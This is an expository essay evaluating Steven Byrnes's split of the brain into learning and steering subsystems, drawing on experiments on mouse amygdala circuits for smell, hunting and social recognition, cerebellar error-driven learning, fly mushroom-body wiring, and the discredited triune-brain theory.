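An experiment with mice supports the view that predictors use more than what the animal can see. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, mice chose between two options whose chances of reward changed without warning. Their dopamine release best matched models in which the mouse kept updating its beliefs about the hidden state of the task. A predictor that can use such a belief could perhaps also use an abstract idea like debt, but the experiment did not test this.

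Byrnes finds support for the many separate predictors in the anatomy of the amygdala, where neighbouring groups of neurons connect to different targets. But he concedes that his evidence for them is not very solid. Distinct connections would also be consistent with circuits that the genome built for particular behaviours.

### From a first taste to a plan

Byrnes illustrates the loop with his desire for prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake. He once ate a slice and has wanted another ever since. Before that first slice, his cortex had already learned about cakes, forks and bakeries, mostly by predicting his next sensory inputs. A simulation in *Cortex and subcortex play distinct roles over learning* (Farrell and Toyoizumi, 2026) suggests that such general knowledge is especially useful when the source of reward keeps changing.

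When he first bit into the prinsesstårta, fixed circuits in his medulla responded to the sugar and fat with salivation, other bodily reactions and a very positive evaluation. Their response was stronger than his predictors had forecast, so the predictors adjusted. The cortical neurons active at the time included those that represented eating prinsesstårta, so from then on just thinking of the cake produced a more positive evaluation.

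Byrnes orders thoughts about the cake by how real they seem, from idle musing, to a possible plan, to a firm decision, to a forkful on its way to the mouth. Each kind of thought often comes just before the next, and the most real ones often come just before actual cake. Value can therefore spread backwards, as it spread from biting to seeing in the worked example. Each step towards the cake scores a little higher than the last, so the loop favours thoughts that move the plan forward.

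Eli Tyre, a commenter, noticed a flaw in an earlier version of this account. Byrnes had suggested that a thought seems real when it strongly activates the idea of eating cake. But a vivid fantasy of eating cake activates that idea far more than the thought of looking up a cash machine on the way to buy eggs, even though the trip to the cash machine is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes replied that some signal in the cortex must distinguish plans from fantasies and that the predictors learn to use it. In January 2026 he rewrote the passage so that it no longer says what the signal is. His reply is plausible, since people can usually tell when they are daydreaming, but it doesn't explain how the brain turns a liking into a plan.

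*Social agency* doubts that the cortex works out such a plan. It suggests that Byrnes has learned from other people to connect hunger and thoughts of food with ordering something. That may well be true of cake, because most people have seen someone order food. But it explains less about a plan that nobody has demonstrated, and it doesn't explain why a person would copy this habit and ignore countless others.

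Other predictors can interfere with a plan. Someone who feels sick may find it unpleasant to order a cake for next week, even though they know they will be well by then. In Byrnes's account, one predictor signals that the plan will lead to eating, and the Steering Subsystem rates the plan lower because of the nausea. The person may order the cake anyway, because the predicted valence is high enough or because they think of themselves as someone who plans ahead. Byrnes explains a hunger strike as a similar conflict between innate drives.

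Byrnes suspects that rats rely on valence alone for anything more than a few seconds away, while humans and other primates also use their more specific predictors. Researchers could test this with a version of the nausea example, by making rats feel sick and then letting them work for food that would arrive only after they had recovered. If he is right, nausea should put the rats off less than it would a person, provided that they weren't too ill to work.

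## Innate behaviour that depends on the amygdala and striatum

Byrnes puts most of his learned predictors in the striatum and amygdala. If both regions start out useless, an animal should not need them for anything it does well without practice. Experiments on smell, hunting and grooming suggest that animals need them for some such behaviour.

### Smells that need no learning

A laboratory mouse avoids the smell of a fox even if it has never met one. Its nose has many types of receptor cell, and all the cells of one type send their fibres to the same two spots in the olfactory bulb. These spots, called glomeruli, lie in the same places in every mouse. The bulb passes the signals on to several regions, including the piriform cortex, which is the largest cortical area for smell, and the cortical amygdala, a patch on the amygdala's surface that develops from the pallium.

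In *Distinct representations of olfactory information in different cortical centres* (2011), Dara Sosulski and colleagues traced the fibres from single glomeruli. In the piriform cortex, the fibres spread out with no apparent order. In the cortical amygdala, the fibres from a given glomerulus always ended in the same broad patch, though patches from different glomeruli overlapped. This gives the genome a predictable route from a particular receptor to a particular place in the forebrain, which it lacks for hawks and debts.

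Root, Denny and colleagues (2014), in *The participation of cortical amygdala in innate, odor-driven behavior*, tested whether mice use this route. They released an odour into one quarter of a box. A mouse that ignored the odour would spend 25% of its time in that quarter. Mice spent about 9% of their time there when it smelled of TMT, a chemical in fox secretions, and about 37% when it smelled of a component of rose oil.

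Root and colleagues gave neurons in the olfactory bulb a protein that silences them in yellow light, then lit only the ends of their fibres in the cortical amygdala. Both figures moved to about 23%, so the mice no longer avoided the fox smell or sought out the rose smell. The responses returned when the light went off. Silencing the cortical amygdala's own neurons also removed most of the avoidance. Silencing the bulb's fibres in the piriform cortex did not, although the team warns that the light may have reached too little of this much larger area.

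They also labelled the neurons that an odour activated and later switched those neurons on with light when there was no odour. Mice avoided the quarter where the light activated neurons labelled with fox odour and lingered where it activated neurons labelled with rose odour. Activating neurons labelled with a neutral odour had no effect.

These results conflict with Byrnes's account of smell. He suggests that the Steering Subsystem receives smells through a separate, little-known set of glomeruli, which would leave the amygdala free to learn. That route may serve other odours, but it was not enough to make these mice avoid TMT. Irritation of the nose does not seem to explain the avoidance either. TMT can activate pain fibres, but mice still freeze at it after losing the nerve that carries the irritation, and they stop freezing if they lose the olfactory bulb.

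In later work from Root's laboratory, *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, Howe, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that stimulating the front of this part of the amygdala drove mice away, while stimulating the back attracted them. Neurons at the front project mainly to the medial amygdala, and those at the back mainly to the nucleus accumbens. Silencing the neurons that project to the accumbens abolished the attraction to rose oil and left the avoidance of TMT intact. Silencing those that project to the medial amygdala weakened the avoidance but not the attraction.

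In one test, the researchers labelled a few hundred neurons at the back that had responded to TMT. Activating these neurons attracted the mice, even though TMT itself repels mice. A neuron's effect therefore seems to depend on its location and where its fibres go, as one would expect if the genome had laid out the circuit.

How the circuit sorts good smells from bad is still unclear. The team recorded 345 neurons in 13 mice that smelled six odours. They could identify the odour from the neurons' combined activity, but found no pattern shared by attractive odours that set them apart from repellent ones. The Simons Foundation's *Surprising Codes for Innate Behavior* (2017) describes an earlier study that likewise found that the cortical amygdala and the piriform cortex encode odours in similar ways despite their different wiring. Howe and colleagues suggest that an odour attracts or repels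 according to the balance of activity between the two sets of output neurons. This remains a proposal because they did not know which of the recorded neurons belonged to which set, and mice with their heads held still did not show their usual attraction and avoidance.

Learning can still change these responses. *The Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Learned Modulation of Innate Olfactory Behavior* reports that mice need part of the frontal cortex to adjust an innate response to an odour after training. Byrnes would expect the learned adjustment to depend on the cortex, but he would not expect the innate response to depend on the amygdala.

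### Hunting

The central amygdala develops from the striatal zone and sends fibres to the brainstem. In *Integrated Control of Predatory Hunting by the Central Nucleus of the Amygdala* (2017), Han, Tellez and colleagues activated the central amygdala in mice with light or a drug, and the mice attacked insects and artificial prey. According to the John B. Pierce Laboratory, where the senior author worked, the mice chased prey they had never seen and bit sticks and bottle caps. Yale Scientific's *The Hunt Is On* (2017) reports that they did not attack other mice.

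Fibres that run to the periaqueductal grey drive pursuit, while those that run to the reticular formation, lower in the brainstem, control the neck and jaw during biting. Damage to either pathway impaired only the behaviour it controls. Mice with a damaged biting pathway bit with half the usual force. The senior author says in *Scientists switch on predatory kill instinct in mice* (2017) that these mice "fail to deliver the killing bite".

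The stimulation experiments are weaker evidence for an innate skill stored in the amygdala than they seem. In Byrnes's model, artificially activating a learned predictor would start the reaction it predicts, so a mouse would hunt even if its hunting predictor normally had to learn what counts as prey. The damage to the two pathways is better evidence, but mice get better at catching insects with practice, so a lesion might remove a learned refinement. Silencing the central amygdala in a mouse during its first encounter with a cricket would be a stronger test.

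The amygdala may also encourage hunting without organising it. *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour* notes that stimulation in these rodent experiments worked only when prey or something like it was present, which suggests that it strengthens the animal's response to what it sees. Pathways from the hypothalamus to the periaqueductal grey have similar effects, so the central amygdala is one of several regions that can promote a hunt. Agência FAPESP reports that stimulated mice did make chewing movements with nothing in their mouths, but chewing is only one part of hunting. *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting*, a review, adds that researchers do not yet know how the same pathway to the periaqueductal grey can trigger both pursuit and defence.

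### The order of a rat's grooming

Rats often groom in a fixed sequence that they do not need to be taught. They start with fast, tight strokes around the nose, then stroke with one paw, then make larger strokes with both, and finally lick the body. Howard Cromwell and Kent Berridge (1996) used a toxin to make small lesions at different places in the striatum and pallidum, then watched how the rats groomed.

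After damage to one site near the front of the striatum, slightly more than a cubic millimetre in size, the rats could still make all the movements in the sequence but often did not complete them in the usual order. Damage to the pallidum impaired the movements but left their order intact.

However, the sequence does not seem to originate in the striatum. Berridge had earlier shown that rats whose forebrain had been disconnected from the brainstem could still sometimes produce it. The brainstem apparently contains the basic pattern, and the striatum makes the rat follow it reliably.

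Byrnes could argue that the striatum learned to do this. An adult rat has groomed itself thousands of times, and the striatum could have learned the order of the movements as the brainstem produced them. This is plausible because the striatum is known for forming habits, but nobody has shown that it happened. The explanation would fail if the same lesion disrupted the first sequences a young rat produced.

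### Telling males from females

The medial amygdala receives signals about other animals' scents and connects to the parts of the hypothalamus that control mating and fighting. In *Neuronal Representation of Social Information in the Medial Amygdala*, Li, Mathis and colleagues (2017) used miniature microscopes to watch about 200 neurons at a time in this region in ten male and eight female mice. Over several months, each mouse met adult males, females and pups, and sniffed bedding that smelled of rat.

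Some of the sorting was present before the mice had any sexual experience. Of the neurons that responded, 76% reacted only to other mice and 5% only to the rat smell. In virgin males, females, males and pups each activated between 44% and 48% of neurons. These sets of neurons overlapped, but the researchers could still use their combined activity to tell a male visitor from a female one, and were more accurate when they included more neurons.

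Sexual experience then sharpened the distinction, and the change lasted. In males, the change involved oxytocin, a signalling molecule with a role in social behaviour. Like the similar change in the hypothalamus, this could mean that the medial amygdala learns what females smell like, or that experience adjusts a circuit that already recognises their smell.

Another experiment partly supports adjustment. *Oxytocin signaling in the medial amygdala is required for sex discrimination* reports that male mice lost their preference for females when one type of medial amygdala neuron lacked the oxytocin receptor. Changing oxytocin signalling in adults altered their preferences from moment to moment, too quickly for them to have relearned the difference between the sexes. Other evidence suggests innate construction. *Synaptic, cellular, and circuit mechanisms underlying sex differences in behaviors*,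 a 2026 review, notes that before puberty, male mice have more excitatory synapses in the left medial amygdala than females do.

But the medial amygdala also handles information that must be learned. In *The posteroventral part of the medial amygdala nucleus glutamatergic neurons*, a 2026 study, some neurons responded to the scents of particular individuals, and silencing them disrupted the mice's behaviour towards familiar individuals. Recognising a cage-mate requires stored information about that animal, although different scents might activate different neurons without any learning. The medial amygdala seems to combine innate information about which kinds of animal matter with what the mouse has learned about them.

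### Where the border could run

Byrnes could move some of these nuclei (clusters of neurons) to the Steering Subsystem. The table divides the amygdala according to the evidence and includes the basolateral amygdala, which researchers associate mainly with learning what is good or bad.

| Part of the amygdala | Embryonic origin | What it appears to do | Likely side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basolateral | Pallium | Learns which events predict good or bad outcomes | Learning |
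| Cortical | Pallium | Produces unlearned attraction to some smells and avoidance of others | Steering, at least in part |
| Central | Striatal zone | Promotes hunting, feeding and defence | Unsettled |
| Medial | Mixed | Sorts other animals by kind, and changes with experience | Mostly Steering |

Redrawing the border between the two subsystems is reasonable if it follows some rule other than "this part turned out to be innate". Byrnes generally uses embryonic origin, which would justify moving only a little of the medial amygdala into the Steering Subsystem. Morales, Desfilis and Medina (2025), in *Development of catecholaminergic neurons of Otp-lineage in the medial extended amygdala*, found small groups of neurons there that come from an embryonic zone of the hypothalamus. The same rule would leave the cortical amygdala in the Learning Subsystem, because it comes from the pallium like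 the rest of the cortex.

Drawing the border by cell type does not solve the problem either. Howe and colleagues note that whole-brain atlases group the front of the region they studied with the medial amygdala and the back with the evolutionarily older cortex. This border would put the avoidance of fox odour on the steering side, as Byrnes would want, but leave the attraction to rose oil on the learning side, even though both responses are innate.

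He could also treat these regions as relays. The cortical amygdala, for example, would pass a signal from the nose to a circuit in the Steering Subsystem, which would select the response. This account fits hunting and grooming fairly well, since the brainstem seems to produce most of the behaviour. Smell is harder to explain this way, because the fibres that mice need for their attraction to rose oil lead to the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the Learning Subsystem. Many of the cortical amygdala's connections also stay within the region, so it may process the signal as well as pass it on.

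His remaining option is to add these nuclei to the small exceptions he already allows, such as the olfactory bulb. The human amygdala takes up less than half a percent of the brain's volume, so the learning subsystem's share would stay above 90% even if he excluded the whole amygdala. The exceptions might also matter less in people, who rely on smell less than mice do. *Human Primary Olfactory Amygdala Subregions Form Distinct Functional Networks* describes the role of the human cortical amygdala as still needing clarification.

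But the border is supposed to predict what a region does from where it lies, so volume is the wrong measure. Within the amygdala, location no longer predicts well whether a group of neurons has an innate or a learned function. Three of the four parts in the table have a plausible innate role, and more candidates are appearing. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* describes neurons where the amygdala meets the hippocampus that make father mice more likely to attack pups. Learning also turns up in unexpected places. *Encoding of odor information and reward anticipation in anterior cortical amygdaloid nucleus* (Shiotani, Tanisumi and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of reward anticipation right beside the region that handles innate responses to smell.

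The model probably still holds if all three parts are removed from the Learning Subsystem, because they are close to sensory receptors or muscles, while most of the rest of the subsystem is not. The cortical and medial amygdala are only two connections away from the receptors in the nose, so signals reach them along routes that the genome can specify. The central amygdala is similarly close to the muscles, through the brainstem. The addressing problem applies to concepts such as debt, which form much further from both the receptors and the muscles.

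A single exception in the main body of the striatum or cortex would weaken Byrnes's model much more. The striatum consists largely of one kind of neuron repeated millions of times, so nothing would distinguish an innate part from its neighbours. If the cubic millimetre that keeps a rat's grooming movements in sequence turned out to work before the rat had ever groomed, Byrnes could no longer assume that any other piece of the striatum had learned what it does.

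## The cerebellum as a learner taught by error signals

The cerebellum repeats one circuit even more strictly than the striatum does. Its teaching signal also arrives from the brainstem on separate fibres, so experimenters can block the signal or produce it artificially and see what the animal learns. For simple reflexes, this makes the cerebellum the clearest example of a region that learns from brainstem signals.

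### The circuit and its learning rule

Most signals enter the cerebellum along mossy fibres, which carry information about sensations, the position of the body and the activity of the cerebral cortex. Mossy fibres end on granule cells, which have about four inputs each. The output fibre of a granule cell rises towards the surface, splits in two and runs sideways as a parallel fibre, contacting many Purkinje cells. Purkinje cells are large neurons whose input fibres form flat, richly branched trees. A mouse Purkinje cell has 30,000 to 40,000 inputs, and a human one may have 500,000 or more.

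Purkinje cells provide the only output of the cerebellar cortex, the cerebellum's folded outer layer. They inhibit neurons in the deep nuclei beneath it, and those neurons excite movement centres elsewhere in the brain. Because Purkinje cells fire almost constantly, they normally suppress the deep nuclei. When they pause, the nuclei fire more, which can start a movement.

Each Purkinje cell also has a climbing fibre, which comes from the inferior olive, a cluster of neurons in the medulla. The fibre winds around the cell and makes hundreds of contacts, so a single impulse produces a complex spike, a large and distinctive burst of activity. Complex spikes occur only about once a second, which is too seldom to guide a movement in progress, but they can still mark when an error occurred.

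David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 proposed that the climbing fibre teaches the Purkinje cell how to respond to its parallel fibres. Marr thought that it strengthened the synapses active at the time, while Albus thought that it weakened them. Masao Ito's experiments in the 1980s found weakening. A simple version of the resulting Marr-Albus-Ito theory is

Δw = −α × x × (c − c₀)

Here w is the strength of a synapse between a parallel fibre and a Purkinje cell, x is how active that synapse was shortly beforehand, c is the activity of the climbing fibre, and α is the learning rate. Later theorists added c₀, the climbing fibre's background activity, so that synapses could recover as well as weaken.

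| What the climbing fibre does | c − c₀ | Recently active synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Fires because of an unexpected error | Positive | Weaken |
| Fires at its background rate | Zero | Stay the same |
| Falls silent | Negative | Strengthen |

Dopamine spreads widely through the striatum, but a climbing fibre reaches only about ten Purkinje cells. Different parts of the cerebellum can therefore learn from different errors.

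### Learning to blink on time

In eyeblink conditioning, an animal hears a tone and then feels a puff of air on its eye. At first it blinks only after the puff, by reflex. After a few hundred trials it also blinks at the tone, and times the blink so that the eye is closed when the puff arrives. If the tone starts 250 milliseconds before the puff, the theory explains the learning as follows:

1. Mossy fibres carry the tone to the granule cells. Different granule cells fire at different moments after the tone begins.
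2. The puff excites the olive at 250 milliseconds, and the climbing fibre fires.
3. Synapses that were active shortly before this weaken. If the rule covered exactly the previous 100 milliseconds, it would affect synapses active between 150 and 250 milliseconds after the tone began and leave the earlier ones alone.
4. Over many trials, the Purkinje cell loses more and more of its excitation during that interval, until it pauses.
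5. The pause releases the deep nuclei, which close the eyelid just before the puff.

Recordings support most of this chain. *Changes in complex spike activity during classical conditioning* describes how Purkinje cells acquire a pause that shares many features with the learned blink. In *Dynamic modulation of activity in cerebellar nuclei neurons during pavlovian eyeblink conditioning*, ten Brinke, Heiney and colleagues (2017) found that some neurons in the deep nuclei fired more during learned blinks and others fired less. By controlling the neurons with light, they showed that the increase moves the eyelid. In *Climbing Fiber Regulation of Spontaneous Purkinje Cell Activity and Cerebellum-Dependent Blink Responses*, learned blinks began an average of 163 milliseconds after the cue and peaked at 236, so they were not an immediate reaction to it.

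Climbing fibres are essential for this learning. In *Climbing fibers provide essential instructive signals for associative learning*, researchers used light to silence the olive in mice during each puff. The mice did not learn to blink at the cue, although the cue and the puff still came together. *Acquisition phase-specific contribution of climbing fiber transmission to cerebellum-dependent motor memory* reports a similar result for eye movements. Mice inside a rotating striped drum normally learn to follow the stripes more accurately, but they improved little or not at all when researchers blocked their climbing fibres.

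Learning has to stop once the eye closes in time, or the synapses would keep weakening. The deep nuclei contain neurons that inhibit the olive, and these become active along with the neurons that close the eye. Their inhibition cancels the olive's response to the expected puff. The climbing fibre then keeps firing near its background rate, and the synapses stop changing.

Jeansok Kim, David Krupa and Richard Thompson tested this explanation in rabbits in 1998. A rabbit that already expects a puff of air after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the puff is no surprise. When the researchers used a drug to block inhibition in the olive during this second stage, the rabbits learned about the light. Recordings also showed that the olive's input to the cerebellum declined as rabbits learned.

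The same inhibition explains how an animal unlearns the blink if the puffs stop. The tone still activates the inhibitory neurons, but no puff offsets their inhibition, so the climbing fibre fires below its background rate and the synapses recover. In 2002 Javier Medina, William Nores and Michael Mauk found that blocking this inhibition prevented unlearning, while blocking excitation of the olive caused it.

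The weakening of synapses is the least certain part of the theory. In 2011 Martijn Schonewille and colleagues reported normal learning in three kinds of mutant mouse whose parallel-fibre synapses did not weaken in standard tests. Ito and two colleagues later weakened the synapses in some of these mutants by using different stimulation, so the 2011 finding does not refute the theory.

In 2014, Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues reported a result that is harder to explain. They replaced the cue with direct stimulation of the parallel fibres, which removed the sequence of different granule cells that step 3 relies on. The Purkinje cells still learned to pause at the right time, so each cell seems able to store the delay itself. In this account, the climbing fibre still provides the teaching signal, but the learning rule needs more than one adjustable number per synapse.

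Eyeblink conditioning fits the two-part model well. Hesslow's laboratory has conditioned ferrets whose cerebral hemispheres were no longer connected to the brainstem, so the cerebellum and brainstem can learn the response without the cortex. The genome has to connect the olive neurons that respond to the eye with the part of the cerebellum that controls the eyelid, but it does not have to specify the tone that comes to trigger the blink. Most of a mouse's granule cells also form after birth, so the cerebellar cortex can do little that is useful in a newborn.

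### Why granule cells mix their inputs

A Purkinje cell more or less adds up its inputs, which limits what it can learn from them. Suppose an animal should blink at a tone or a light, but not when both come together. If each is enough to cause a blink, the two together will cause a stronger one. A granule cell that fires only for the combination solves the problem. If the tone and the light each have a weight of 1 towards blinking, and the combination has a weight of −2, the total for both is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

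The genome cannot specify in advance which combinations of inputs will matter, but the cerebellum can provide a great many. A hundred mossy fibres can form about 3.9 million different groups of four. Inhibition keeps most granule cells quiet at any moment, so two similar situations can activate quite different sets of cells, which neuroscientists call pattern separation. In *Convergence of pontine and proprioceptive streams onto multimodal cerebellar granule cells*, Huang, Sugino and colleagues found single granule cells that combine signals about the body's position with signals from the pontine nuclei, which relay messages from the cerebral cortex.

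Engineers would normally train this middle layer too, using backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error. Byrnes thinks backpropagation is difficult or impossible to do with neurons. Random mixing avoids the difficulty because only the last set of connections has to learn, and a three-factor rule can train those.

This randomness is also why Byrnes thinks a Purkinje cell has to learn what its inputs mean. If a granule cell signals "tone while crouching" in one animal, the corresponding cell in that animal's identical twin may signal something unrelated, so natural selection could not build innate knowledge into the Purkinje cell's connections. Byrnes claims only that the mixing is random within small clusters of cells, so different parts of the cerebellum can still receive different kinds of input.

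### Random wiring in the fly

The fruit fly is a good test of this argument because its brain is small enough for researchers to trace the connections. Its mushroom body resembles the cerebellum in design, whether or not the two share an ancestor. About 150 projection neurons carry signals from the fly's 51 glomeruli to some 2,000 Kenyon cells, which mix them as granule cells do. The Kenyon cells connect to a few dozen output neurons, and dopamine helps adjust those connections. Projection neurons also send odour signals to the lateral horn, which controls unlearned reactions to smells, so the fly too has separate regions for learned and innate responses.

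In 2013 Sophie Caron, Richard Axel and colleagues traced the inputs of one Kenyon cell in each of 200 flies. Nothing about the glomeruli, including the odours they respond to, predicted which ones connected to the same cell. But the team identified only about half of each cell's inputs, and combining cells from 200 flies could have hidden a weak pattern.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, found such a pattern by tracing 7,102 inputs to 1,356 Kenyon cells in a single fly. They compared the result with 10,000 randomly connected simulated networks. One group of projection neurons, nearly all of which respond mainly to food odours, supplied 1,916 inputs, when about 1,422 would be expected by chance. These neurons also converged on the same Kenyon cells unusually often. Their fibres tend to end near one another, so a Kenyon cell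 in that area is likely to connect to several of them.

In a simulation, the real wiring was worse than random wiring at distinguishing odours, except when all the signals came through the food-related neurons. The bias might therefore help a fly learn about different foods but make it worse at learning about other smells. The team did not test this in flies.

Genes seem to set at least some of the biases in this wiring. Hayashi, MacKenzie and colleagues (2022), in *Mushroom body input connections form independently of sensory activity in Drosophila melanogaster*, studied flies without a protein that most odour receptors need. Most of the flies' odour receptors had therefore never worked, though they could still smell a few things, such as acids. The researchers traced the inputs of 250 Kenyon cells in these flies and 250 in normal ones, and found that each type of projection neuron connected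 to Kenyon cells about equally often in both groups.

A similar arrangement exists for vision. *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* reports that Kenyon cells sample visual inputs at random, but from a restricted set. Of the 7,851 neurons that carry visual signals into the central brain, only 469 supply one group of these cells, directly or indirectly. Apparently, the genome determines which signals can be mixed and how common each one is, but the exact combinations are random. This is consistent with Byrnes's claim of local randomness.

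However, random mixing does not rule out innate responses as firmly as he suggests. A given odour activates different Kenyon cells in different flies. But in *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses* (2020), Mittal, Gupta and colleagues found that output neurons respond similarly across flies without any learning. An output neuron receives signals from many Kenyon cells, so their individual differences average out, just as polls of two random samples of 1,000 voters give similar results even though the samples contain different people.

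This could give a newly hatched fly a mild innate attraction to food, even through a randomly wired circuit. If food odours have more inputs, and so activate more Kenyon cells, an output neuron that adds up the active cells will respond more strongly to food in every fly. But the neuron could not distinguish two odours that activate the same number of cells, because the total doesn't show which ones fired. Random mixing therefore allows crude innate preferences in the next layer but prevents detailed innate knowledge.

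Learning can use the detail that averaging loses, and the patterns don't have to come from real smells. In *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies*, Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues (2020) artificially activated arbitrary sets of projection neurons, and flies learned to treat the resulting patterns as cues.

### Structure in the mouse cerebellum

Evidence from flies matters to Byrnes's argument only if mammals mix signals in a similar way. In 2023 Tri Nguyen, Wei-Chung Allen Lee and colleagues used electron microscopy to map part of a mouse's cerebellar cortex. Granule cells shared mossy-fibre inputs more often than random wiring would produce, and the connections from granule cells to Purkinje cells were also selective. Simulations suggested that the shared inputs make the circuit more resistant to noise while barely reducing the number of patterns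 it can represent. This wiring is sensible and does not require innate knowledge. The mouse already had weeks of experience, so the map cannot show how much of the structure was there from the start.

Order in the connections from granule cells to Purkinje cells could be a bigger problem for Byrnes, because learning is supposed to happen there. In *Stereotyped spatial patterns of functional synaptic connectivity in the cerebellar cortex*, Valera, Binda and colleagues (2016) found that a Purkinje cell's working inputs follow a pattern that depends on the cell's position and recurs across mice. *What Can We Learn from Synaptic Connectivity Maps about Cerebellar Internal Models?* explains that many other synapses are present but silent, and that repeated stimulation can make them work. The pattern is therefore largely a matter of which synapses work, as one would expect if learning had produced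 it.

The recurrence across mice could also be due to learning, since laboratory mice have similar bodies and similar lives. *Cerebellar connectivity maps embody individual adaptive behavior in mice* supports this. The maps lost their structure in young mice and later formed again in patches, and differences between adult maps corresponded to differences in how individual mice moved. The structure that existed before this loss remains unexplained. If it helped very young mice to move, it would be a candidate for innate content.

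The mixing layer can also learn. *Representation learning in cerebellum-like structures* (Rudelt, Mikulasch and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which stimulating a rodent's whiskers or face changed the connections from mossy fibres to granule cells. The connections usually weakened, but they strengthened when the researchers blocked inhibition. Nicotine, which imitates a natural signal linked to attention, could also turn weakening into strengthening. In flies, lasting memories of a rewarded odour increased the number of contact points in the mixing layer that responded to that odour.

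These changes weaken Byrnes's explanation of why evolution would use random mixing, because the brain seems able to train two layers in a row. They don't affect his main argument, since a layer that starts out random can still improve with experience.

### Whether the teacher is fixed

In the simplest version of the theory, the olive signals a fixed set of errors, such as a puff of air to the eye. But in a 2015 study of eyeblink conditioning in mice, Shogo Ohmae and Javier Medina found that climbing fibres signalled both an unexpected puff and the absence of an expected one. The fibres also came to respond to the cue that predicted the puff. This resembles the reward prediction error that many researchers attribute to dopamine neurons, except that the predicted event is an air puff rather than a reward such as juice.

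A fixed olive could produce such changing signals if its inputs changed. *Delayed Complex Spike Response Evoked by Conditioned Stimulus Encodes Movement Onset Time* proposes that the cue activates only a few olive neurons before training. After training, the cue also activates the inhibitory neurons in the deep nuclei, which reset the olive's natural rhythm, and many olive neurons then fire together after a delay. On this account, the cerebellum's learned response to the cue alters its own teaching signal.

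Other climbing fibres respond to rewards. In 2018 William Heffley, Court Hull and colleagues trained mice to release a lever at a visual cue. Climbing fibres were more active with correct movements that predicted a reward than with mistakes, the opposite of what would be expected if they signalled only errors of movement. The next year Dimitar Kostadinov, Michael Häusser and colleagues found climbing-fibre signals for the expectation, delivery and omission of a reward.

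Reward fits the two-part model as well as a puff of air does, since the Steering Subsystem evaluates both. The expectation of reward is harder to fit. A fixed circuit in the medulla can't learn that a particular picture predicts water, so some learning region must supply that information. It could come from the deep nuclei or from the cerebral cortex, whose motor areas influence the olive through a chain of nuclei in the upper brainstem.

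The olive therefore belongs to the Steering Subsystem by location, but some of the signals it sends to the cerebellum probably originate in the Learning Subsystem. The same was true of the song-error signals in zebra finches. Silencing the route from the cortex to the olive would show how much the cortex contributes. If climbing fibres then still responded to a puff of air but no longer to a picture that predicts reward, that would mean they normally carry a mixture of innate and learned signals.

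### Byrnes's 300,000 predictors

Byrnes can accept a teaching signal from the cortex because his own theory of the cerebellum includes one. He is dissatisfied with the usual statement that the cerebellum learns from motor errors, because it does not explain how the brain identifies an error. He proposes that the cerebellum monitors signals passing through the nervous system, learns to predict them and sends the same signals early. For example, if a pattern of activity usually comes 0.3 seconds before a command from the cortex, the cerebellum learns to issue the command as soon as the pattern appears. The cortex's own command then arrives and shows whether the prediction was right.

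This would make up for delays in the nerves and the cortex. Chris Miall, Daniel Wolpert and colleagues made a similar proposal in 1993, comparing the cerebellum to a Smith predictor, a device in control engineering that estimates the result of a command before the delayed measurement arrives. Critics have doubted that synapses could learn from a signal that arrives so late. Byrnes replies that even a memory trace of 200 milliseconds would last long enough for a signal from the toes to arrive.

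He estimates that the human cerebellum contains about 300,000 of these predictors. It has about 15 million Purkinje cells, and he assumes that each group of about 50 shares a teaching signal and pools its output. The figure of 50 comes from mice, so the estimate could easily be several times too high or too low.

The learned blink fits this theory only in part. The cerebellum does send the blink command before the reflex would, but the signal that teaches it indicates a puff rather than a command to blink. The lead of up to 250 milliseconds is also much longer than the delay in the reflex, so the cerebellum is anticipating an event outside the body as well as compensating for slow nerves. The reward signals are also hard to explain this way, because it isn't obvious what command a prediction of reward would replace. Researchers could test the theory by comparing the signals that climbing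 fibres carry to one small patch with what that patch's output controls.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay asked how the scheme would handle feedback, since a signal sent early might change the signal it was meant to predict. Byrnes guessed that each prediction covers an interval shorter than the delay in its loop, and that this interval might adjust itself as predictions succeed or fail. He called this idle speculation, and he has not simulated the whole theory.

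His account of wants does not depend on the theory being right. He points out that a person can live independently and hold down a job without a cerebellum. The few known people born without one usually learn to walk and talk late and move clumsily, and some have cognitive or emotional difficulties. They still have ordinary wants, so other parts of the brain can produce wants without the cerebellum, even if it contributes to motivation.

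## Brain evolution and the triune brain

Dividing the brain into a part that learns and a part that runs on instinct resembles an older theory that neurobiologists have abandoned. In the 1960s and 1970s, the American neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed that the human forebrain consists of three formations that evolved one on top of another. He called this the triune brain, and its lowest layer is the "lizard brain" of popular books. The table follows the summary in *Art therapy and neuroscience*, a review that covers several myths about the brain.

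| Layer | Supposed origin | Main regions | Supposed job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoreptilian | Reptiles | Basal ganglia, parts of the midbrain and of the tissue just above it | Instinctive and routine behaviour |
| Paleomammalian | Early mammals | The limbic system, a ring of structures around the top of the brainstem | Maternal care, vocal communication, play |
| Neomammalian | Later mammals | Neocortex and thalamus | Perception, reasoning, language |

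MacLean's own version was subtler than the popular one. In a passage quoted in *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*, he compared the formations to "three interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence, memory and sense of time, and said that behaviour depends on how they interact. But according to *Neural and Mental Hierarchies*, he also thought that their different chemistry and anatomy could lead to conflicts in communication.

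McGill University's *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain* partly blames the astronomer Carl Sagan for spreading the theory. The theory also suited a much older belief that people must suppress a beast within themselves, which *Refocusing neuroscience* finds in Darwin and long before him. Some psychiatrists found the theory useful too, suggesting that depression resembles the submissive behaviour that keeps the peace in groups of animals. That idea could be right even if nobody has a reptilian layer, so its appeal is not evidence for MacLean's anatomy.

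### Parts older than reptiles

MacLean was wrong about the order in which brain structures evolved. Mammals and today's reptiles descend from a common ancestor that lived about 320 million years ago, and reptiles have their own versions of the structures he thought first appeared in mammals. The basal ganglia are far older than reptiles, since even the earliest jawed fish had them, according to Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain*.

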